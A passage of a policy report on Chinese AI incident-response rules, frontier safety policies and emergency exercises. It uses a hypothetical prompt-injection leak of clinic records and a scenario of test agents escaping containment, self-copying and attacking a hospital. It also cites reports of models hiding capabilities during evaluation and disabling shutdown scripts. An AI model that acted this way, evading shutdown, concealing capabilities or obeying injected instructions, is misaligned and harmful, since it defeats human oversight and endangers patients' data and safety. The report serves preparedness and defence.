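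The national standard uses "abnormal behaviour" to mean unusual access and traffic on a network. The category would therefore cover an AI agent that had stopped obeying its operator only if the agent caused such access or traffic. An agent that misused permissions it already had might cause neither.

### How a provider assigns a level

The provider grades an incident by considering how important the affected services and data are, how much the business has lost and how much harm society has suffered. There are four levels:

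- Level 1, "especially major": for example, AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security.
- Level 2, "major": for example, a mass leak of sensitive personal data.
- Level 3, which AI Safety in China translates as "significant".
- Level 4, "general".

The examples are more helpful than the factors, because "important" and "serious" can mean very different things to a bank and a games company.

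Suppose a company in Shenzhen runs an AI assistant for a chain of clinics. An outsider hides an instruction in a document that the assistant reads, and overnight the assistant sends the medical records of two million patients to the outsider's server. The company notices in the morning and suspends the service for two days.

Data security is the best category because the leak is the main harm, although the outsider's trick was also a cyberattack. On the first factor, medical records are highly sensitive. The business loss is moderate because the clinics can work without the assistant for two days. The social harm is considerable because criminals could use the records for fraud or blackmail. The incident closely resembles the guide's example of a mass leak, which makes it Level 2. Level 1 would be hard to justify unless the records exposed, for example, the health of military officers. An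 assessor who gave more weight to the short interruption might choose Level 3.

That disagreement would not affect how fast the company reported, because the guide calls for immediate reporting at Level 3 and above. The law's separate four-hour limit depends on the grading criteria attached to the CAC's reporting rules, not on the guide's levels, so the company would have to grade the leak again. Those criteria also draw on GB/T 20986-2023, so the results should be similar. The company would also have to report the intrusion to the police and, under Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law, promptly inform the patients.

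### What the guide asks companies to do

Most of the work falls under preparation, the first of the guide's four phases. Digital Policy Alert describes an overall response strategy, a detailed management plan, and separate measures for different categories and levels of incident. A provider should also form an incident response team, train it regularly and hold exercises. AI Safety in China adds procedures for escalating problems to more senior people. For management details, the guide refers to GB/T 20985.1-2017, an older national standard on security incidents in general, so a company with a good cybersecurity team would find much of this familiar.

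The technical preparation is more specific to AI. Providers should keep a knowledge base of security risks, keyword lists for catching harmful content, and collections of test questions that they update regularly. They should also protect their data, configure their systems securely, strengthen their defences against attacks and arrange outside help. In the clinic case, a test set that included documents with hidden instructions might have exposed the weakness before an outsider did. A keyword list would not have helped, because the assistant was sending genuine medical records.

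The second phase is monitoring and early warning. Providers should monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters (its weights), as well as the traffic on their systems, in real time and with automatic alerts. At the Shenzhen company, an alert about unusual outgoing traffic could have woken someone during the night. Monitoring the parameters would not have detected anything, because the outsider never altered the model.

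In the response phase, the team assesses the incident, assigns it a level and activates the right plan. It then investigates, contains the damage, restores the service and tests it before users return. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model. Suspension is quick, but retraining may take days or weeks, so a company relying on retraining would need another way to contain the damage in the meantime. The Shenzhen company could stop the assistant from reading outside documents until it had a proper fix.

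In the last phase, review and improvement, companies should first examine what went wrong. They should then update their strategies and manuals, share what they learned, evaluate their arrangements regularly and run simulation exercises. Exercises therefore take place both before and after an incident, which makes sense because a team that has just handled a leak can rehearse the corrected procedure while the details are fresh.

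Together, these tasks make a much fuller emergency plan than Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires. They cover most of the items in Article 16 of the Plan Measures, but not moving people to safety. A developer that followed the guide could probably satisfy both articles with one document, after adding its legal deadlines and a signature.

### Status and limits of the guide

The guide is part of TC260's Practice Guides series, which does not create legal duties. The preface to a draft in the same series, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, describes Practice Guides as standards-related technical documents that spread knowledge and offer guidance on practice. AI Safety in China writes that the guide requires companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but that requirement comes from the Cybersecurity Law and the CAC's reporting rules.

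It may still influence what regulators expect, because an official judging after a leak whether a provider had prepared properly would find few other Chinese documents to use for comparison. The Han Kun lawyers report that the first group in the Shanghai cyberspace office's list of typical enforcement cases for 2025 concerned companies whose neglect of security had led to leaks, and that all of them were penalised. This shows that a company can expect regulators to act after a leak, but not that anyone inspects emergency plans beforehand.

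The guide is criticized mainly for what it leaves out. AI Safety in China finds that it deals mostly with known, near-term risks, refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks, and does not mention other dangerous misuse or the loss of human control. The headline of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) presents the guide even more narrowly, as a tool for controlling content, though the article acknowledges that it addresses a range of risks. The guide's use of misinformation as an example for the highest level gives that reading some support, but its categories for equipment failures, data and attacks count against it.

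AI Safety in China also argues that the guide's procedures could serve for more advanced risks later. This is persuasive for the general arrangements, because a company needs a team on call, alerts and the ability to suspend a service whether a model is leaking records or attacking a power company. It is less persuasive for the specific measures. Neither suspending a service nor retraining a model stops an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere, and a team that had practised only the guide's examples would not have rehearsed finding the copies.

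## What developers would have to prepare and practise for a severe AI emergency

Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require frontier safety policies, so that developers look early for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a pathogen. Developers also need an emergency plan, and staff who have practised it, for finding escaped copies of an agent. A team that had rehearsed that search might still not know whether the company's next model could help someone make a pathogen.

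### What a frontier safety policy commits a developer to

The policy researcher Holden Karnofsky, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, calls the promises in such a policy "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. People who disagree about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe can still accept such a rule, because the burdensome safeguards apply only once a model has the specified capability.

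Suppose a developer's threshold for biology is that a model must not enable people with basic training to do work that normally takes a specialist. The developer tests each new model with questions and multi-step tasks. It also runs an "uplift" study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only other tools. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer's policy might require it to filter requests, restrict access, guard the model's weights more closely or hold back the release.

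In China's emergency framework, setting thresholds and choosing measures are part of prevention and preparedness, while repeated testing is part of monitoring and early warning. Zhang and colleagues compare this testing to the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity.

The comparison with earthquakes is only partly right, because a good result on a capability test is weaker evidence of safety than a seismometer that records nothing is of still ground. A seismometer records even unexpected tremors, but a capability test finds only what its designers thought to look for. TC260's Framework 3.0 also cites reports of models that noticed they were being evaluated and concealed what they could do.

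### What regulators would require

To register a public AI service, a provider currently follows GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security requirements. The provider prepares documents on its training data, data labelling and monitoring plans, and its model must then pass an assessment covering 31 security risks. To register under Zhang and colleagues' proposal, a provider would also have to submit a frontier safety policy with these documents and have its model tested for catastrophic risks as part of the assessment.

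At a minimum, the policy would name several dangerous capability thresholds above the current model's level and state what the provider will do at each. Regulators could adopt the test suite developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute. The proposal leaves open whether developers would set their own thresholds, as California's Senate Bill 53 allows, or regulators would prescribe them. Zhang and colleagues add that a future AI law would give the requirement a firmer basis than a standard can.

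They find a precedent in a February 2024 draft of the security requirements, which told providers to attend to long-term risks such as models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The drafters had therefore considered such risks, but the 31 risks in the 2025 standard concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, which suggests some reluctance to include them.

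Registration is a convenient time to check a developer's safety policy, but it comes late. The Hangzhou agents escaped during testing, before their developer had a public service to register. A safety policy could still require tests during training, and a regulator could ask to see the results. But if the regulator looked at the policy only when the company applied for registration, nobody outside the company would have checked it before the agents escaped.

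### Why a safety policy cannot replace an emergency plan

A safety policy determines when a developer must add safeguards, while an emergency plan determines who acts once something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in safety policies, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes, than in emergency plans, which they compare to fire escapes.

The Hangzhou developer might have had an excellent policy that required stronger isolation of the test environment when tests showed that the agents were close to a threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. If the isolation had held, there would have been no emergency. Once it failed, the staff would have needed to know things that a list of capability thresholds doesn't cover: which engineer could halt all the tests, who had the cloud company's night number, and whether to destroy the copies or keep them as evidence.

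Zhang and colleagues' definition of a full frontier safety policy has four elements, including contingency planning for emergency response. But the legal minimum they propose mentions only thresholds and safeguards, so a developer could meet it without preparing an emergency plan. Regulators could close this gap by also requiring a response plan and regular exercises.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that thresholds set in advance trigger planned measures automatically, which avoids improvising during a crisis. This helps when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. During an incident, however, someone first has to work out what is happening, including where any copies of the model are, and this cannot be learned from earlier test results.

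An emergency plan cannot replace a safety policy either, because even a well-drilled team can do little once a model has given thousands of users usable instructions for a weapon.

The paper acknowledges that safety policies work best against dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that they depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their word. Developers that check themselves may hide or underreport problems, while government rules may become rigid. For response and recovery, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers should be able to suspend internal as well as public access to a model, call on outside experts vetted in advance, and rehearse past incidents and near misses. Cloud companies could cut off the hardware that a runaway system needs. The paper also cites a 2025 RAND report by Elika Somani and colleagues, which sets out protocols for detecting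 and containing a loss of control, though for Western institutions.

Some AI companies have failed to keep their safety commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised to publish safety frameworks. None of the three had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic, which had published the first frontier safety policy in 2023, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

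Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should make such policies binding. A legal duty would stop a company from quietly abandoning its policy, but would not ensure that the policy was good. Zhang and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of a pause gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. A mandatory exercise would help, because faking a decision in front of observers is harder than writing a reassuring document.

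### What Chinese developers do now

Chinese developers' safety promises are mostly about testing and fixing models. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and deal promptly with weaknesses. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and had five new signatories.

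The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions, convened the session that produced the update. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association's main role was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not seem built to test advanced models. It is not an inspectorate, and it may struggle to notice if a signatory neglects its promises.

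In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a fuller model for a safety policy, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they hope developers will adopt. It has two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model that approaches one needs stronger protection and more oversight before work proceeds. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Developers can use standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills to see how close a model is to that line. The framework also covers cyberattacks and loss of control, and includes a recommendation that developers predict a model's capabilities before training it.

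The yellow line would also be useful in an emergency plan. A developer could require a responder to be on site whenever staff test a model close to the line, because an escape by such a model is more likely to matter.

Concordia AI's survey, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found published test results from only three of 13 Chinese developers. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results. Outsiders have also tested some Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. AI Safety in China, describing what are probably the same tests, reported that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

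Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and by August several models had crossed a key threshold.

Developers' practice changed in the second half of 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically for this skill and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000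 of them critical or high in severity. The delay is close to an if-then commitment in practice, although Z.ai seems to have decided on it for this one model and not under a published rule.

In October ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for model alignment and preparedness. "Alignment" means making a model act as people intend. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed, and its work includes monitoring risks and preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*). Chinese media described Seed as the first advanced AI laboratory in the country with a separate department for this work. ByteDance had reportedly formed another unit for AI data and safety in August, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) mostly describes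 work on training data.

The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reported that Seed began by recruiting ten researchers and promised them computing resources comparable to those of its model-building teams. Seed also plans to have outside institutions validate its work. The direct line to the head of Seed may matter most in an emergency, because a safety team that has to go through a product manager could lose hours. The announcements do not make clear whether Yan could stop a test without asking anyone.

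### What a developer's plan should contain

No Chinese rule prescribes an emergency plan for a runaway model. The contents below are based on what staff would have to do in the Hangzhou case. A developer could add them to the cyber plan it already needs.

| Part of the plan | What it should settle | Use in the Hangzhou case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | One named person on duty, with two deputies | Someone can act at midnight without waking the chief executive |
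| Activation criteria | Observable signs, with no need to prove harm | An agent contacts an address outside the test environment |
| Authority to suspend | Which tests and services that person may stop, and whom to warn first | All related tests stop; hospitals that use the public service get notice if it must stop too |
| Logs | What to copy, where to keep it and who may delete it | The records connect the break-ins in three provinces |
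| Contacts | Night numbers for cloud companies, regulators, police and critical customers | Staff can ask for the isolation of the servers in Guangdong |
| Restoring service | Conditions for restarting and who signs | Testing stays off until staff have accounted for every known copy |

The activation criteria need the most care. If they refer to "serious harm", the duty manager will spend the first hours looking for harm instead of stopping the agents. Better criteria describe events that an engineer can see on a screen, such as a stop command that has not worked after five minutes or an agent using a password that nobody gave it. Low thresholds will cause false alarms, which are tolerable when they interrupt a test that can usually wait until morning, but less so when they interrupt a service that hospitals use. The plan could let the duty manager stop any test on suspicion, but require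 stronger evidence or a second opinion before cutting off public access.

People also need to know that the company will not punish them for a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for the causes of a failure rather than a culprit. A duty manager who expects a blameless review is more likely to raise the alarm.

Agents must not be able to interfere with the means of stopping them. Framework 3.0 reports that models have altered or disabled a shutdown script, so a script on the same machines is not enough. The developer also needs to be able to cancel the agents' passwords and cut their network connections from a separate system. Logs also need to be on a separate system, because an agent that can edit its own records can mislead investigators.

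Stopping a copy of an AI agent can conflict with preserving evidence, because wiping a server removes both the agent and its traces. A sensible default is to disconnect the server from the network at once, then copy its memory and disk before anyone deletes anything. Doctors may need a machine back sooner, so the plan should name the person who can make an exception.

Contacts at cloud companies help little if the night staff don't trust the caller, and staff have reason to be careful because an attacker could pose as an AI developer to get a competitor's servers shut down. The developer and the cloud company should agree beforehand on how to confirm a request and on what the cloud company may do without a government order. Their contract can cover servers that the developer rents but not those that the agents rented under somebody else's name, so for those the plan needs a way to bring in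 the police or the regulator.

The people who most want to restart should not make that decision. Before a restart, someone outside the model team should confirm that engineers have found the cause, replaced every exposed password and repeated the failed test under stronger isolation. A condition that covers "every known copy" would miss any unknown ones. The developer can't prove that there are none, but it can keep watch for a stated period and tell the authorities what it has not been able to check.

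### Building a scenario under GB/T 46791-2025

A detailed scenario makes the plan easier to write, and drafters can build one using the method in the national standard GB/T 46791-2025. The standard applies to governments and their departments, but other organisations can use it as a reference.

Drafters first choose a scenario that is plausible, typical or high-risk. It should have severe consequences, need several parties to respond, and exercise as many tasks as possible. They can base the choice on past events, trends and expert judgement, or on a matrix that combines likelihood and severity.

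The matrix is poorly suited to AI emergencies. It combines five levels of likelihood and five of severity into four grades of risk. An event with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood is graded "general", the second-lowest grade, the same as a very likely event with trivial consequences. Nobody has good figures for the likelihood of a severe AI emergency, so a small change in a guess could move the scenario off the list. Drafters would do better to rely on near misses and on expert judgement, which the standard suggests for rare events without reliable statistics.

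They then write the scenario's background, its development and its consequences. The development has four periods, which fit the Hangzhou case well:

- In the latent period, the agents copy files for six hours and nothing stops working.
- The outbreak comes when the hospital group loses its patient records.
- The emergency continues while copies run on the rented servers.
- It subsides as engineers find the copies and hospitals restore their records.

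Drafters also identify what could make matters worse, such as a password that works at several companies, and when a decision would change the outcome. In Hangzhou, most of those moments fall in the latent period. Consequences include deaths and injuries, financial losses, interrupted services, public alarm and any further emergencies.

The standard's sample summary form has a box for similar events in China and abroad. Drafters could enter two disclosures reported in IT Home's *国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门*. OpenAI notified more than 100 outside organisations of unexpected behaviour by its agents, and Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had tried to access American government websites without being instructed to. Drafters would probably leave the boxes for pollution and evacuation empty.

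Next, drafters list the tasks in each of the four phases of emergency management and fill in a sheet for every task. The sheet records why the task matters, who leads it, who helps, how they coordinate, what steps they follow, and which people and equipment they need and which they have. For "find the copies in Guangdong", drafters might write that the task matters because the agents could attack the hospital again if anyone misses a copy. They would find it hard to name the lead body, which is useful to discover while planning rather than during an emergency.

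A comparison of needs with present capabilities follows. If the search needs six people who can read agent logs, in two shifts, and the company has three, the drafters record how it will find the others, who is responsible and by when. Finally, they check the plans against the scenario on six points:

- whether the plans cover every task;
- whether different plans agree on duties, reporting, resources and the handover of command;
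- whether each task has complete and consistent arrangements for who leads and who helps;
- whether the procedures are practical and fast enough;
- whether people could still do the task if, for example, communications failed;
- whether the necessary teams and equipment exist or can come from elsewhere.

After the plan is in force, regular exercises on the same scenario test it and lead to revisions.

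### A tabletop exercise on the Hangzhou case

The developer in Hangzhou could run the exercise in three hours around a table. Its duty engineers, managers and lawyers would take part, along with staff from a cloud company and a hospital, and officials from the local cyberspace office and the police. According to the Tsinghua textbook on exercise design, the core organisers should include people of different backgrounds from each participating body. Hospital staff, for example, would help the planners make the hospital's part of the scenario realistic. The people who have to make decisions in the exercise should not see the script.

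In the story, the agents escape at 23:00. The timetable and all the times in it are illustrative.

| Exercise clock | Time in the story | What participants learn | What they must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 23:40 | A test agent has contacted an outside address, and the duty manager does not answer the phone | Whether to activate the plan, and who decides |
| 0:25 | 00:20 | The stop command has ended most of the agents, but others are using a logistics company's passwords | Which other tests to stop, and what to preserve |
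| 0:50 | 01:30 | Copies are running on rented servers in Guangdong, and the cloud company asks the caller for proof of identity | How to isolate the servers, and which authorities to inform |
| 1:15 | 03:00 | The agents have entered a software company and a hospital group, and can read the developer's internal chat | Whom to warn, and by what means |
| 1:40 | 05:00 | The hospital group loses its records and wants its servers wiped, while police want the evidence | Who decides, and how patients stay safe |
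| 2:10 | 09:00 | No known copy is still running, and a manager wants to resume testing | Whether the conditions for restarting are met |
| 2:30 | None | The story ends | What failed, and who will fix it by when |

The unanswered phone tests whether the deputies know that they have authority. The compromised chat tests whether the response team can continue when communications fail, which the standard covers. If the agents can read the team's messages, staff need another channel that they agreed on before the emergency.

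The Plan Measures set no pass mark for exercises, so the developer would have to choose its own. These criteria are also illustrative, and all times refer to the story:

- Someone with authority stops the affected test within 15 minutes of the first alert.
- The cloud company receives a request that it can verify and act on within 30 minutes of the discovery of the copies.
- The first report reaches the authorities within an hour of the discovery of the outside break-in, well inside the usual four-hour limit for serious incidents.
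- The hospital group receives a usable warning by 03:30, before it loses its records.
- Nobody wipes a server before copying the evidence, unless the named person makes an exception for patients' safety.
- Nobody restarts the test until a person outside the model team has confirmed the conditions.

The developer should fail the whole exercise if it misses the deadline for stopping the test or warning the hospital, because either delay could kill people. Outside evaluators would be more likely than the company's own staff to record such a failure. They should also record near failures, such as a warning that went out on time only because one engineer happened to know a doctor.

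After a tabletop exercise, the developer should test the practical steps by calling the night-time contact numbers without warning, cancelling a harmless AI agent's passwords, and restoring a service from a clean backup.

### Models that nobody can recall

In the Hangzhou exercise, the developer still controls the original model. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, notes that developers cannot recall such models and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by retraining or manipulating the models. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement of GLM-5.3 that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

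The decision-maker's authority to suspend an open model therefore has little effect once the weights are published. The developer can close its own online service and ask websites to take down the files, but existing copies will keep working. It can still warn likely targets, explain to investigators how the model behaves and help defenders repair the flaws the model exploits. A developer that releases weights should run the exercise a second time, with the attack coming from a copy that someone else controls. Several of the pass criteria would not apply in that version, and participants would spend most of their time on warnings and repairs.

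A staged release such as Z.ai's gives defenders a head start. Two weeks is enough to fix some serious flaws, but hospitals and factories often take longer to update their systems. The developer can also use the time to look for reasons not to publish at all, if it has decided beforehand what would count as one.

Chinese scholars have proposed stricter limits on what developers may publish. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a three-level plan from Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators, submit advanced technology to security assessments and export controls, and in principle keep closed the technology most sensitive for national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar the publication of weights that could help people find weaknesses in computer systems or work out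 how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Her rule, read strictly, would probably have stopped the release of GLM-5.3.

An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little at present. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This is a fair point about attacks by states or attacks that need thousands of copies of a model, but it is less convincing for a single intrusion into a hospital, which may need only one copy on rented machines. Axios reported that, in the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

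Developers also have reason to keep publishing open models, because government bodies, banks and the armed forces can run them offline, without sending data to a supplier that could cut them off. In an emergency, a hospital with its own copy keeps its service when the developer shuts down, but it also keeps using a faulty model unless somebody tells the hospital to stop. Developers could reduce that risk by letting organisations register for urgent safety notices.

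The government has begun to consider controls on the most advanced models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of export restrictions and bans, and required companies to register relevant exports in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the draft's thresholds for models: 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the size and ranking thresholds apply to models trained on "important data", which would cover fewer models.

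These thresholds somewhat resemble those in a frontier safety policy, but they measure a model's size and standing, not what it can do to a hospital or a power grid. A smaller model that is good at hacking could fall below all of them. The ministry also named technologies that let AI write and modify malicious code by itself. But Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety, encourage open-source devt and sharing* reported that technology already public through open-source releases would fall outside the controls, and that open-source development would qualify for automatic licences. Depending on how officials use those licences, the draft could delay or prevent some future releases, but it would not help with a model that people have already downloaded.
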